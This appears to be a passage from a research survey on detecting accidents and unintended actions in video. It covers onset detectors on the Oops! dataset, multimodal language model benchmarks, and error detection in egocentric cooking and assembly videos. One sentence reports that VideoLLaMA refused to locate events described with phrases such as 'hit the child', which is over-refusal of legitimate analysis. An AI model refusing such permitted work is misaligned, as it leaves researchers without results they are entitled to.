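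This suggests that context mainly helps a detector tell whether a window comes before or after the accident. Several seconds of surrounding video can show this for most windows, but they don't reveal the exact moment of change. Duka and colleagues offer another reason for the difference. They locate the onset with a classifier trained on far more intentional and unintentional windows than transitional ones, although localization depends on the transitional class.

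Duka and colleagues also use context through a conditional random field, a layer that chooses labels for the whole sequence at once. It gives each possible sequence of labels the score

score = sum over windows of (score for moving from the previous label to this one + the network's score for this label)

and returns the sequence with the highest total. Suppose that the network labels one window in the middle of the man's fall as intentional. The layer will usually overrule it, because moving from "unintentional" back to "intentional" has a low score. This raised classification from 74.3% to 76.9% in their best model.

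The layer learns these scores from labels in which no clip returns to intentional action once it becomes unintentional. If the man stumbled, recovered and delivered every plate, the layer would therefore tend to label the rest of his walk as unintentional. A reward learner could then discard the frames that show the goal.

### Training on marks that disagree

The detectors so far treat an annotator's mark as exact, although annotators often differ by half a second or more. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Temporal Modeling for Unintentional Action Localization*, replaced each mark with a probability curve. For a mark at time y, the curve has the value

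p(t) = exp( −(t − y)² / (2σ²) )

at time t. This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, scaled so that its peak is 1. The constant σ sets its width. If σ is a quarter of a second, a moment a quarter of a second from the mark has the value 0.61 and a moment half a second away has 0.14. A prediction that narrowly misses the mark therefore costs less than one that misses it widely.

Suppose that three workers watch the tray clip. One marks 4.7 seconds, when the man's foot comes down near the edge of the rug, another marks 5.1, when the foot catches, and the third marks 5.8, when the dishes leave the tray. Xu and colleagues combine the three curves and start with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, on the assumption that the middle mark is the most likely to be right. With σ at a quarter of a second, the combined curve has these values:

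| Time | Who marked it | Value of the combined curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 s | First worker | 0.39 |
| 5.1 s | Second worker | 0.57 |
| 5.8 s | Third worker | 0.26 |

The detector learns to reproduce this curve. Its highest point is close to the middle mark, but the other two still contribute.

During training, each mark's weight is multiplied by a reliability value, which is 2 when the model's current prediction coincides with the mark and falls linearly to 1 at a chosen distance. If the model predicts 5.0 seconds and the chosen distance is one second, the reliabilities are 1.7, 1.9 and 1.2. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.25, 0.57 and 0.18, so the third worker's mark now counts for less. This can help when that worker was careless, but it also shifts the labels towards what the model already predicts, so an early error could reinforce itself. Limiting reliability to between 1 and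 2 keeps the effect small.

The model passes features from a Kinetics network to an LSTM, which processes frames in order and keeps a running memory of earlier ones. Three outputs share this memory. The first gives each frame a probability of being the onset, and its loss measures how far these probabilities depart from the annotators' combined curve. The second is trained on the overlap between the predicted accident, which runs from the predicted onset to the end of the clip, and the accident implied by the annotators' marks. The third predicts a single onset time directly. Its penalty for an error is smaller where the annotators' curve is more spread out, so clips on which they disagree widely have little influence on training.

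This model reached 76.1% within one second and 47.2% within a quarter of a second. From the gains that Xu and colleagues report at each step, one can work out where the improvement came from:

| Version | Within 1 s | Within 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with exact marks | 68.3% | 39.2% |
| Curves in place of marks | 72.4% | 39.5% |
| Curves with changing weights | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| All three outputs | 76.1% | 47.2% |

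The curves account for most of the gain at the loose limit, but the two extra outputs account for nearly all of it at the strict limit. Unlike the ordinary three-class loss, these outputs train the model directly on the time of the onset.

The best curve width also differed between the two tasks, even within one model. According to Xu and colleagues, narrow curves gave high classification accuracy but poor localization, because the combined curve had several separate peaks. Very wide curves blurred the onset and made both worse.

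### Learning from successful versions

A detector can also guess the onset from the type of activity. Xu, Chen and colleagues' second paper, *Unintentional Action Localization via Counterfactual Examples* (2022), reports that skateboarding accidents in the training set occur between 1.6 and 4.2 seconds into the clip, and handstand accidents between 2.1 and 6.3 seconds. A network that recognises a skateboard can use this pattern without detecting the fall, but the pattern differs in the test set.

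To address this, the researchers show the network what success would have looked like. They searched YouTube for the activity in each training clip, took the top result and asked three workers to check the matches. This produced 3,004 videos of people apparently doing the same things successfully. For the tray clip, they might find a waiter carrying dishes to a table. An alignment step finds the part of the waiter's video that most resembles the man's walk, and the researchers then join the man's walk to what the waiter did next. This creates a counterfactual example, a version of the clip in which the accident does not happen.

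Two copies of one LSTM process the original and the counterfactual. Training increases

(difference between the two predictions) + 0.6 × (log-probability of the correct labels)

Both versions start with the same walk and differ only in what happens afterwards, so knowing the activity does not help to tell them apart. After training, the detector needs only the original clip.

This method's classification score was 75.1% with a frozen video network and 82.6% with fine-tuning. Increasing the number of counterfactuals from 2,000 to 3,004 raised these scores by 2.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. Splicing in a random, unaligned part of the successful video worked much worse than the full method.

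The comparison is still imperfect, because the counterfactual switches to another person in another room at the join, and the network could respond to that switch as well as to the missing accident. The method also depends on human input, since the written descriptions that accompany Oops! supplied its search terms. Xu and colleagues had to leave out clips that workers had described with "Don't know!", because someone has to recognise what the person was trying to do before the method can find a successful version of it. They describe the method as free of extra annotation, meaning that nobody labelled the new videos as intentional or unintentional.

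### Learning from labels without times

Chakravarthy and colleagues trained a detector without any onset marks. It learns only from the two activity labels on each W-Oops clip and has to infer when the intended activity and the accident take place. In one clip, a man tries to hit a ball with a bat and lands on his face. Ordinary action recognition models label the whole clip "faceplant". The detector should instead mark one segment as "hit ball" and a later one as the fall.

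The model gives every moment two attention weights between 0 and 1, one for its relevance to the intended activity and one for its relevance to the accident. It also scores each activity at each moment. For each activity, it averages the highest-scoring moments to get a single score for the clip. Training compares these clip scores with the two human labels, so moments that help identify an activity should gain weight.

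Left to itself, the model could give every moment full weight for both labels, which would satisfy the human labels but locate nothing. Chakravarthy and colleagues prevent this with two penalties. One grows when the two sets of weights overlap too much. The other compares their average times:

penalty = max(0, (average time of intended activity − average time of accident) / clip length + margin)

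It is zero when the intended activity comes early enough before the accident and positive otherwise. Some of the timing therefore comes from the assumption that intended activity comes first, not from the video. That assumption suits fail clips but excludes cases where a person trips and then carries on.

Even so, this output is closer to what a reward learner needs than an onset alone, because it pairs a stretch of video with the activity the person intended. However, the activity has to come from the fixed W-Oops list, and the scores are not comparable with those of the three-class detectors.

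### How the detectors compare

The table lists the published scores on Oops!, in per cent. A dash means the researchers reported no localization score for that setting.

| Detector | Classification | Within 1 s | Within 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen video network, linear classifier** | | | |
| Restoring order (2020) | 49.8 | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Predicting the middle clip (2020) | 50.0 | 52.0 | 25.3 |
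| Playback speed (2020) | 53.4 | 65.3 | 36.6 |
| Kinetics (2020) | 53.6 | 69.2 | 37.8 |
| Whole-clip contrast and paired order (2022) | 60.9 | 70.5 | 41.3 |
| **Frozen video network, LSTM on top** | | | |
| Counterfactual examples (2022) | 75.1 | – | – |
| Probability curves (2022) | 79.2 | – | – |
| **Fine-tuned, or trained on onset labels throughout** | | | |
| Playback speed (2020) | 61.6 | – | – |
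| Whole-clip contrast and paired order (2022) | 61.9 | – | – |
| Kinetics (2020) | 64.0 | 75.9 | 46.7 |
| Three-stage training, 3D network (2022) | 74.0 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
| Three-stage training, frozen image network (2022) | 76.9 | 72.8 | 42.8 |
| Transformer over the clip | 77.9 | 72.4 | 39.9 |
| Probability curves (2022) | 81.6 | 76.1 | 47.2 |
| Counterfactual examples (2022) | 82.6 | 81.2 or 74.5 | 55.4 or 46.5 |

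The two classification scores for probability curves are derived from the gains that Xu and colleagues report over the 2020 Kinetics networks. They call their frozen setting "linear", but it has an LSTM on top of the frozen network, so the rise from 53.6% to 79.2% does not come from better video features alone. Each of their papers gives one localization result without naming the setting, and the table lists both under fine-tuning.

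The localization scores for counterfactual examples are uncertain. Xu and colleagues report gains of 5.3 and 8.7 points over the fine-tuned Kinetics network, which would give the method scores of 81.2% and 55.4%. They also describe its gains over the transformer as similar, but those scores would be 8.8 and 15.5 points above the transformer's. If they meant the frozen Kinetics network instead, the method's scores would be 74.5% and 46.5%.

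Classification improved much more than localization between 2020 and 2022, whether or not the uncertain result is counted. The best fine-tuned classification score rose by 18.6 points. Localization rose by at most 5.3 points with a one-second tolerance and 8.7 points with a quarter-second tolerance. Without the uncertain result, those gains shrink to 0.2 and 0.5 points. The transformer and both versions of the three-stage method classify far better than the fine-tuned 2020 network but localize worse.

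The better classification scores help a reward learner discard footage that clearly comes after an accident, but they help less in finding the last moment when the action was still going as intended. Even the model with probability curves misses that moment by more than a quarter of a second in over half the clips.

Differences of a point or two mean little here because the detectors were tested differently. Duka and colleagues used the test set from the original paper, Zatsarynna and colleagues used the smaller one in the later release, and both papers by Xu and colleagues use only 3,593 clips. According to the counterfactual paper, this last number excludes clips in which most workers had found no failure. Excluding them probably makes the test easier, since they have no clear onset to find. Yet the gains in both papers are calculated exactly from the scores published in 2020, which suggests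 that the older detectors were not retested on these clips. The two papers also classify single frames, while the others classify one-second windows.

In the table, the fine-tuned 2020 network and the model with probability curves, both pretrained on Kinetics, localize better than the transformer, which started from scratch, and the three-stage models, which started from scratch or from still images. Learning to name ordinary actions from video may help a network detect when motion changes. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the transformer the same pretraining and the same test clips.

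## Can multimodal language models tell what went wrong and what was meant?

The detectors described so far choose from fixed labels and return a time. A multimodal language model can instead answer questions about a video in ordinary sentences. Given the tray clip, it could reply that the man wanted to bring the dishes to the table, and that he fell about five seconds in because his foot caught on the rug. A reward learner could use the first part of that reply directly as a written goal, which an onset detector cannot supply.

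When someone falls in a video, the frames show the fall, but the model has to infer the person's goal from the scene and from what people usually do. Most published tests evaluate whether the model can identify what happened or why an action failed, and they rarely score its statement of the goal.

### Scoring answers in words

Sentences are harder to score than onset predictions, which only have to fall close enough to the annotators' marks. Suppose the reference answer for the tray clip is "The man trips on a rug and drops the dishes", and a model answers "He loses his footing and the plates smash". A program that counts shared keywords would give the answer no credit. A second language model used as a judge can recognise the paraphrase, but it compares the two sentences without seeing the video, so it may penalise a correct answer that differs from the reference. Multiple-choice questions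 avoid both problems, but a model may find the right option by eliminating the others.

These methods can rank people and models differently. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) asked people and models to guess a hidden event in a video. A language model then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how closely each guess matched reference answers, and gave VILA-1.5, an open model, a higher average than people (2.18 against 1.92). Human raters, who scored correctness, rated people higher (4.11 against 3.25). But human raters may be biased towards long answers. When the task was to describe a whole video, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the highest marks for detail, and its descriptions averaged 111 words, compared with 21 for people's.

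### Explaining why an action failed

*Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (Grover, Vineet and Rawat, 2024) tested whether early video models could explain why an activity had turned from intentional to unintentional. The test used 3,500 Oops! clips for which workers had written down the reason. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answer with the written reason and scored it from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the scores from five attempts per clip.

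The models often hallucinated, describing things that were not in the video. Grover and colleagues noticed that repeated attempts occasionally produced a correct answer, so they designed a prompting method called Dream of Thoughts. The model first writes several summaries of the video, then receives them back as a multiple-choice question and picks one. It uses that summary to write several possible goals and picks one of those. Finally, it writes several reasons why the person might have failed to reach that goal and picks one as its answer.

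Video-ChatGPT, the best of the models, scored 0.242 with a plain question and 0.236 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The other models scored between 0.026 and 0.154 with plain questions. Dream of Thoughts raised Video-ChatGPT's score to 0.279. The score fell to 0.180 when the model wrote only one summary instead of choosing among several, probably because a wrong summary misled the later steps.

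Telling Video-ChatGPT the person's goal had a much larger effect, raising its score from 0.242 to 0.621. Knowing that a man wants to carry dishes to a table greatly narrows what could have gone wrong. A reward learner, however, has to infer the goal. Dream of Thoughts produces a goal in its second step, but Grover and colleagues scored only the final reason, so their results do not show how often the goal was right. The last prompt also presupposes a failure, so the model never has to determine whether one occurred.

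Their multiple-choice test is also a weak check. The wrong options were reasons from other videos, plus "None of the above", so a model could reject many of them by subject alone. Even so, without the goal, Video-ChatGPT scored only 0.240 when its answers were graded by keywords. It scored 0.457, nearly twice as much, when GPT-3.5 graded them.

### Finding an accident from its description

UAL-Bench tests a narrower skill, since the model is given a description of the accident and only has to find when it happens. Abdullah and colleagues tested three models that process video directly and a two-step method. In the two-step method, one model captions a frame from each second of video, and a language model, Llama 3, uses the captions and their times to locate the accident. The table shows the percentage of Oops! clips in which each method found the onset.

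| Method | Within 1 s | Within 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| VideoChat2 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| VideoLLaMA | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| VideoLLaMA, fine-tuned on Oops! clips | 23.2 | 5.6 |
| VideoLLaMA captions, read by Llama 3 | 38.1 | 9.2 |
| BLIP-2 captions, read by Llama 3 | 39.3 | 10.3 |

The published random baseline is 15.3% within one second, but it picks times between 0 and 34 seconds. The clips average 8.3 seconds, so most of its guesses fall after the clip has ended. Random guesses within the clip would be right about a quarter of the time, so all three video models did worse than chance before fine-tuning.

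Abdullah and colleagues blame the way these models handle time. VideoLLaMA takes eight evenly spaced frames from a video of any length without information about when each one occurs, so it cannot reliably give the time of an event in seconds. The two-step method works better because it lists times beside the captions, but it still scores far below the 65.3% that the playback-speed detector achieved without a description. A stricter scoring rule accounts for some of this difference, but the same change lowered the human score by only about 15 points.

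Some models also refused to answer. Descriptions containing phrases such as "hit the child" or "shoot a gun" triggered VideoLLaMA's safety training, which is a practical problem for using such models on footage of accidents.

### Guessing a hidden event and revising the guess

Chinchure and colleagues designed BlackSwanSuite to test whether models can explain unexpected events and change their explanations when new evidence appears. They took 1,655 clips from the Oops! test set and split each into the lead-up, the unexpected event and the aftermath.

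For the tray clip, a worker would first watch the man walking and write three guesses about what happens next, such as "he puts the tray on the table". The worker would then see him on the floor among broken dishes, reject the guesses that no longer fit and write new ones, such as "he trips on the rug". Finally, the worker would see the middle of the clip and check the guesses again. If a dog had run between the man's legs, "he trips on the rug" would also be wrong.

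The benchmark turns these guesses into 15,469 questions in three tasks. In Forecaster, the model gets only the lead-up and predicts what comes next. In Detective, it gets the lead-up and the aftermath and works out what happened in between. In Reporter, it gets the whole clip. Detective and Reporter include three-option multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions about whether a particular guess is true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

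| | Detective, multiple choice | Detective, yes or no | Reporter, multiple choice | Reporter, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 60.1 |
| Human expert | 90.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 92.0 |

These models date from 2024, and the human figures come from 150 questions per column. The largest gap, 31.9 points, is in the last column, where the model has the whole clip and only has to label a statement about it true or false. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and the ornaments fly towards a woman. Models given the full video accepted a false statement that he "hits the other person".

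Chinchure and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty was visual by giving LLaVA-Video human-written captions of the lead-up and aftermath. Its score on 150 Detective questions rose from 58.6% to 65.0%, and adding a human-written comparison of the two parts raised it to 68.6%. Together, the captions and comparison closed only about a third of the gap between the model's original score and the human score of 90.0% on Detective's multiple-choice questions.

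The models also did worse on a "hard" subset of clips whose hidden event the annotator had failed to guess. GPT-4o scored 57.0% on questions about these clips and 67.1% on the rest. Chinchure and colleagues suggest that models may struggle with highly unpredictable events. But Detective counts a guess as correct if it fits the lead-up and aftermath, so in the hard subset the model had to choose the annotator's plausible but mistaken explanation. The lower score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model understands unlikely accidents.

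BlackSwanSuite has no questions about what the people in its videos wanted, so a model could answer every question about the tray clip correctly without stating that the man meant to serve dinner.

### Measuring surprise

Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, use a multimodal model to find accidents in video without asking it when they happen. Their method, SPIKE, has the model predict what will happen next and measures how much the next frame changes the probabilities of those predictions. They call the predictions beliefs and the size of the change Bayesian surprise.

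At each step, the model receives a written summary of the video so far and the four most recent frames, and writes three short guesses about what comes next. SPIKE then calculates how probable the model finds each guess b, using its negative log-likelihood L(b), which is larger for less likely sentences:

before(b) = e^(−L(b)/τ) / (sum of e^(−L/τ) over the three guesses)

The constant τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the likeliest guess. SPIKE repeats the calculation after adding the new frame, which gives after(b), and compares the two sets of probabilities:

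surprise = sum over the guesses of after(b) × log( after(b) / before(b) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Invented numbers for the tray clip show how it behaves:

| Guess | Before | After another step | After the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| He reaches the table | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| He stops and rests the tray | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
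| He drops the tray | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| **Surprise** | | 0.01 | 1.40 |

The predicted onset is the frame with the highest surprise. This measure can miss a fall because the three probabilities always add up to 1, so surprise depends only on how likely the guesses are relative to each other. If none of the guesses mentions a fall and the fall makes all three less likely by the same factor, the surprise is zero.

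Good guesses are therefore essential, and SPIKE-RL trains the model to write better ones. For each training video, the model produces three sets of guesses, and the surprise scores from each set determine which frames it uses to write a caption. A language model compares the captions with a human-written one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the guesses that led to better captions. The 2,000 training videos are 70% everyday activities and 30% Oops! clips, and the training uses no onset marks.

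On the Oops! test set, SPIKE found the onset within one second in 67.3% of clips and within a quarter of a second in 60.0%. SPIKE-RL reached 69.1% and 62.9%. SPIKE-RL's one-second score is below the 75.9% of the fine-tuned Kinetics detector from 2020, but its quarter-second score is higher than any earlier detector's and slightly above the 62.1% agreement between human annotators.

The quarter-second result needs independent confirmation. Ravi and colleagues state that they score eight frames in any video of up to a minute. In an Oops! clip of median length, eight evenly spaced frames are almost a second apart, so even the best of them would fall within a quarter of a second of the onset only about half the time. Shorter clips would raise this limit, as would accepting a match with any of several annotators' marks, but their accuracy formula uses a single mark. The same results table also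 reports a random baseline that scores 6.8% within a quarter of a second and 2.6% within one second, which is impossible because every prediction within a quarter of a second is also within one second.

The reported tenfold improvement over the same model without SPIKE is also partly due to a weak comparison. Ravi and colleagues asked the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL to label each frame "surprising" or "not surprising", and it found the onset within one second in only 9.6% of clips. With only two labels, the model could not rank the frames it labeled surprising, whereas SPIKE gives every frame a numerical score.

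The evidence that the scores track human expectations is stronger. For 100 Oops! clips, people rated how likely the model's guesses were, once before seeing the new frame and once after. The surprise calculated from their ratings correlated closely with the scores from SPIKE (0.84) and SPIKE-RL (0.87), where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

### Why a surprising event may be intended

Surprise depends on what the viewer expected, while intention depends on what the person was trying to do. Surprise and failure often occur together in fail videos because viewers expect people to succeed, but viewers can also expect a failure or be surprised by something done on purpose.

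Suppose a magician closes her hand around a coin, then opens it to show that the coin has gone. A model gave an empty hand a 2% probability, and the new frame raises this to 96%. The surprise is very high, but the magician did exactly what she meant to do. A reward learner that discarded surprising moments as accidents would discard the result she intended.

An accident can also be unsurprising. Suppose a toddler who has already spilled her juice three times lifts the cup again. If the model gives another spill a probability of 80% and it happens, the model's beliefs hardly change, so surprise is low even though she wanted to drink the juice. A learner that used surprise to filter out accidents would keep this clip and might treat a wet table as her goal.

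The wider tests of SPIKE-RL show the same problem. Ravi and colleagues applied it to FunQA, a collection of humorous and creative videos, where its predicted moments overlapped with the labelled ones by 68.2%. They also tested it on 48 clips of the television comedy *Mr. Bean*, using the audience's laughter to mark surprising moments, and its predictions fell within one second of those moments in 78.7% of the clips. These results show that the method works beyond accidents, but because it also responds to events that performers planned, a high score cannot separate an accident from a joke.

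Surprise could still help by directing a model to the right part of a video. Ravi and colleagues used surprise to choose which frames Qwen2.5-VL received for BlackSwanSuite's Reporter questions. The smaller version of the model improved from 67.2% to 69.5%, and the larger one from 69.4% to 71.7%. Both remain well below the human score of 95.3%.

### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have published a test of how well the leading 2026 models can tell what people in accident videos intended. *OmniCompass* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on locating and understanding events in general video. CogVL's *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026) invited researchers to submit newer systems between February and 15 April, but it scored only multiple-choice answers and left out the yes-or-no questions, on which the 2024 models were furthest behind people. The organisers keep the answers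 for 828 videos private, according to CogVL's *BlackSwan Challenge*, but the Oops! clips and their original descriptions have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

Road accidents have received more attention. *AccidentBench* (2025) tests models on questions about timing, space, intent and goals, mainly in videos of vehicle accidents, and reports significant limitations in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But drivers' goals are a narrow sample of human goals, and a model that can infer where a car is heading may not be able to infer what someone at a kitchen counter is trying to make.

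A system built on Qwen3-VL, an open model, also won a 2026 competition to find the time, place and type of collision in traffic-camera footage. *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026) describes the system, which used the model without further training. It first makes a prediction from the whole video, then refines the time, then locates the impact in a single frame. This suggests that, unlike the models in UAL-Bench, a current general model can provide useful timing when used with a suitable procedure. The competition did not test whether the systems could tell if a driver meant to collide.

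### Do the answers come from the frames?

A model can often guess what went wrong without using the video, for example that someone on a skateboard fell off. Grover and colleagues found cases in which Video-ChatGPT gave the correct reason for a failure when it received the goal but no frames. Its average score dropped substantially without frames but was about the same with one frame as with 100. A single frame can show the setting but not how a movement unfolded, so this model was probably combining the setting with common knowledge about how such activities fail.

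Later models depend more on which frames they receive. When Ravi and colleagues selected frames by visual change instead of spacing them evenly, Qwen2.5-VL's score on BlackSwanSuite fell from 67.2% to between 49.6% and 58.6%. But expectations still cause errors. Chinchure and colleagues describe a clip of a malfunctioning garbage truck in which GPT-4o reasoned step by step from the fact that garbage trucks pick up garbage and reached the wrong answer.

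*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly by removing a segment from each of 100 first-person videos of everyday activity and asking models to describe only what remained. Models tended to fill the gap with the action that would usually happen there, so Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only 38% of cases and GPT-5-nano in 32%. Both models also missed that a video of someone pouring water was running backwards, although they detected an artificial blue tint. If a model's sampled frames skipped the man's fall, it might fill that gap too and report that he had delivered the dishes.

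Relying on expectations is less of a fault when the question is about goals. People do it too, and a man carrying a full tray towards a laid table almost certainly wants to put it there. A test of goal inference therefore needs clips in which the person's goal is not the usual one and the frames show this. For example, the man might walk past the table towards the sink and trip on the way. A model that answered "he wanted to serve dinner" would be relying on the scene and ignoring where he was going.

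## How are mistakes found when the correct procedure is known?

In cooking or assembly, a recipe or plan determines which steps are correct, so a detector can look for departures from it. If a recipe for oatmeal includes water and the cook leaves it out, she has made a procedural error whatever she intended. Nobody has to guess her intention, whereas the annotators of fail clips had to guess people's intentions. She may have left the water out on purpose, so a procedural error is not necessarily unintentional.

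*Error Detection in Egocentric Procedural Task Videos* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines an error as any deviation from a task graph, a diagram of the valid ways to order a task's steps. It contrasts such errors with events like a fall, which viewers can recognise without knowing the task. The survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) adds that a step can look plausible on its own and still come at the wrong time. Knowing the procedure can therefore expose errors that cause no visible disruption. Norman's driver drove well but went home instead of to the fish store. A system that had his planned route would have caught the missed turn.

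### How the errors got into the videos

Most datasets for this task are egocentric, with the camera worn on the person's head. Some contain spontaneous errors, and others contain errors that the researchers asked for.

For *Assembly101*, Sener, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) filmed 53 adults taking apart and rebuilding toy vehicles. The participants had a picture of the finished toy but no instructions, so their errors were spontaneous. The researchers labelled 15.9% of the assembly steps as mistakes and 6.7% as corrections. In one example, a participant attaches the cabin before the interior, which then no longer fits, and has to remove the cabin. This looks like a planning mistake, since the participant meant to attach the cabin but did so too early.

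Errors were also spontaneous in HoloAssist, which Wang, Kwon and colleagues (2023) built from 166 hours of video of people working with objects such as printers, cameras and flat-pack furniture. The person doing each task had only a rough description of it, while an instructor watched the video live and gave spoken guidance. About 6% of the short actions were mistakes. Instructors usually stepped in within five seconds of a critical mistake. Lee and colleagues consider such quick correction unrealistic, because people working alone often carry on for some time before they notice an error.

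*CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) includes both instructed and spontaneous errors in its 94.5 hours of recordings of eight people cooking 24 recipes. For the recordings with errors, participants could improvise errors as they cooked, follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps, or write their own script. They were inexperienced cooks, and many errors in the improvised recordings were accidental. While making cucumber raita, one participant made three errors on purpose and also forgot to peel the cucumber.

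The errors in EgoPER, the dataset that Lee and colleagues introduced, were scripted. The researchers drew task graphs for five simple recipes, used them to generate correct and incorrect sequences of steps, and filmed 11 people carrying these out. Of the 386 videos, 173 contain errors. Participants in *EgoOops* (2024) were also instructed to make mistakes, in five of the ten recordings for each task.

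### What an instructed error shows

One of EgoPER's error types is the "slip", such as dropping a tortilla, spilling water or tearing a paper coffee filter. However, the participant who dropped the tortilla was following a script, so a system that treated the label as "unintended" would be wrong about that person's intent.

As with staged fail clips, it matters little that the mistakes are acted if a detector only has to find departures from the recipe, but it matters more if researchers use the detector to find accidents. Someone who drops a tortilla on cue may not flinch or grab for it, so a detector trained on such videos could miss the signs of a real slip.

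CaptainCook4D contains better evidence about intention because the participants annotated their own recordings before a second person reviewed them. The annotations Peddi and colleagues describe include each error's category and description, but not whether the participant planned it. For the scripted recordings, researchers could recover some of this information by comparing the script with the video. An error that appears only in the video, like the unpeeled cucumber, was probably unintentional.

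### One recipe and three cooks

The difference between an error and a harmless variation is easiest to follow in a short recipe. This one is a simplified version of EgoPER's oatmeal:

1. Measure the oats into a bowl.
2. Add water.
3. Microwave the bowl.
4. Add raisins.
5. Add honey.
6. Serve.

The task graph records only the necessary order. The bowl needs both oats and water before it goes into the microwave. After heating, the raisins and honey can go on in either order, but both must be added before serving. The steps that must come before a given step are called its preconditions.

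Suppose that one cook adds the honey before the raisins, a second forgets the water, and a third forgets the raisins. A detector can check each step's preconditions, or it can predict the next step from the usual order and raise an alarm whenever the cook does something else. The two methods give different results:

| Cook | Checking preconditions | Predicting the usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Adds honey before raisins | No alarm | False alarm at the honey |
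| Forgets the water | Alarm at the microwave | Alarm at the microwave |
| Forgets the raisins | Alarm at serving | Alarm at the honey |

At the point where the prediction method seems to detect the missing raisins sooner, the first and third cooks have taken exactly the same steps, heating the bowl and reaching for the honey. A detector that uses only the steps so far cannot tell which of them will add the raisins later, so it must either wait or risk a false alarm.

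### Predicting the next step

*PREGO* (Flaborea, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2024) detects mistakes using two components. One recognises the current step from the video so far. The other is a language model that predicts which step should come next, given the earlier steps and some examples of correct sequences. If the recognised step differs from the predicted one, PREGO reports a mistake.

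PREGO learns only from correct sequences, so it needs no list of possible mistakes. It can in principle catch errors that nobody anticipated, but it also marks a valid step as a mistake if its language model did not predict that step.

The language model can find mistakes without information about what the steps mean. When Flaborea and colleagues replaced the step names with random symbols, such as emojis, precision (the share of alarms that mark real mistakes) stayed at 27.8%, and recall (the share of real mistakes that trigger an alarm) rose slightly from 81.3% to 84.1%. The model was therefore detecting unusual patterns in a sequence, which does not require representing what the person wants.

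### Learning which steps must come first

*Differentiable Task Graph Learning* (Seminara, Farinella and Furnari, 2024) instead learns the preconditions from examples of people completing the task. The method gives each possible link between two steps a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly one step depends on the other. The weights of the links from a step to its possible preconditions add up to 1.

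These weights give a probability for each step that the person has not yet done:

P(step) = (sum of its weights to completed steps) / (the same sum, added up over all steps not yet done)

In the oatmeal recipe, suppose that microwaving depends on measuring the oats and adding the water, with a weight of 0.5 each. Adding water depends only on having started, with a weight of 1. Once the cook has measured the oats, adding water scores 1, microwaving scores 0.5, and the later steps score 0. Dividing the scores by their sum, 1.5, gives a probability of 0.67 for adding water next and 0.33 for microwaving. If the cook then adds the water, microwaving becomes the only step with a score above 0, so its probability rises to 1.

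Training adjusts the weights to make the example sequences as probable as possible. The link between two steps becomes stronger when one repeatedly comes before the other, and an additional term weakens links that the sequences do not support. Seminara and colleagues then detect mistakes by checking whether the current step's learned preconditions are satisfied. When the cook forgets the water, the method flags a mistake at the microwave step because one of that step's preconditions is missing.

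The graph can also encode a habit as a rule. If every cook in the training videos added raisins before honey, the method could treat raisins as a precondition for honey and flag a cook who preferred to add the honey first. More varied examples would reduce this problem.

### Comparing a step with correct versions of it

Checking the order of steps misses a correct step done badly. If a cook adds water but spills half of it on the counter, the step still appears in the right place. Lee and colleagues designed the EgoPED detector to find such execution errors by comparing each step with correct examples.

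EgoPED first assigns every frame to a step, such as "stir". It also detects the hands and the objects they are using, because many errors involve small details such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon. It learns two typical feature patterns, called prototypes, for each step from the correct training videos. A contrastive loss, like those used to train some detectors on fail videos, makes each step's prototypes more similar to frames from that step than to frames from other steps.

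For a new video, EgoPED measures how closely each frame resembles the nearest prototype of its step. It flags the frame if the similarity falls below

threshold = μ + γσ

where μ is the average similarity for that step in a separate set of correct videos, σ is the standard deviation, and γ is a setting between −2 and 2. Suppose that correct stirring has an average similarity of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With γ at −2, the threshold is 0.70. A frame of someone stirring with a knife might score 0.62 and count as an error, while a frame with a spoon might score 0.78 and pass. The majority of frames decides whether the whole step is erroneous.

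A forgotten step has no frames to compare, so EgoPED uses a separate method for omissions. It lists the steps it has recognised, finds the most similar sequence among the training videos, and reports any steps that appear only in that sequence. For the cook who forgot the raisins, the closest training sequence would probably include adding them.

This approach also has trouble with harmless variation. According to Lee and colleagues, using a different tool or ingredient counts as an error even though it does not necessarily change the outcome. For example, someone who stirs the oatmeal thoroughly with a knife has still departed from the recipe.

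### How well detectors find errors of order

Detectors often raise false alarms even when every step is recognised correctly. The table compares PREGO with the baseline that Sener and colleagues trained on labelled mistakes. In some tests, the researchers supplied the true step labels instead of having the system recognise them from video. Assembly101-O and Epic-tent-O are versions of existing datasets that Flaborea and colleagues adapted for detecting mistakes as a video plays. All scores are percentages.

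| Detector and test | Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline, Assembly101 | Video | 30.8 | 46.6 |
| Trained baseline, Assembly101 | True step labels | 48.6 | 62.7 |
| PREGO, Assembly101-O | Video | 27.8 | 84.1 |
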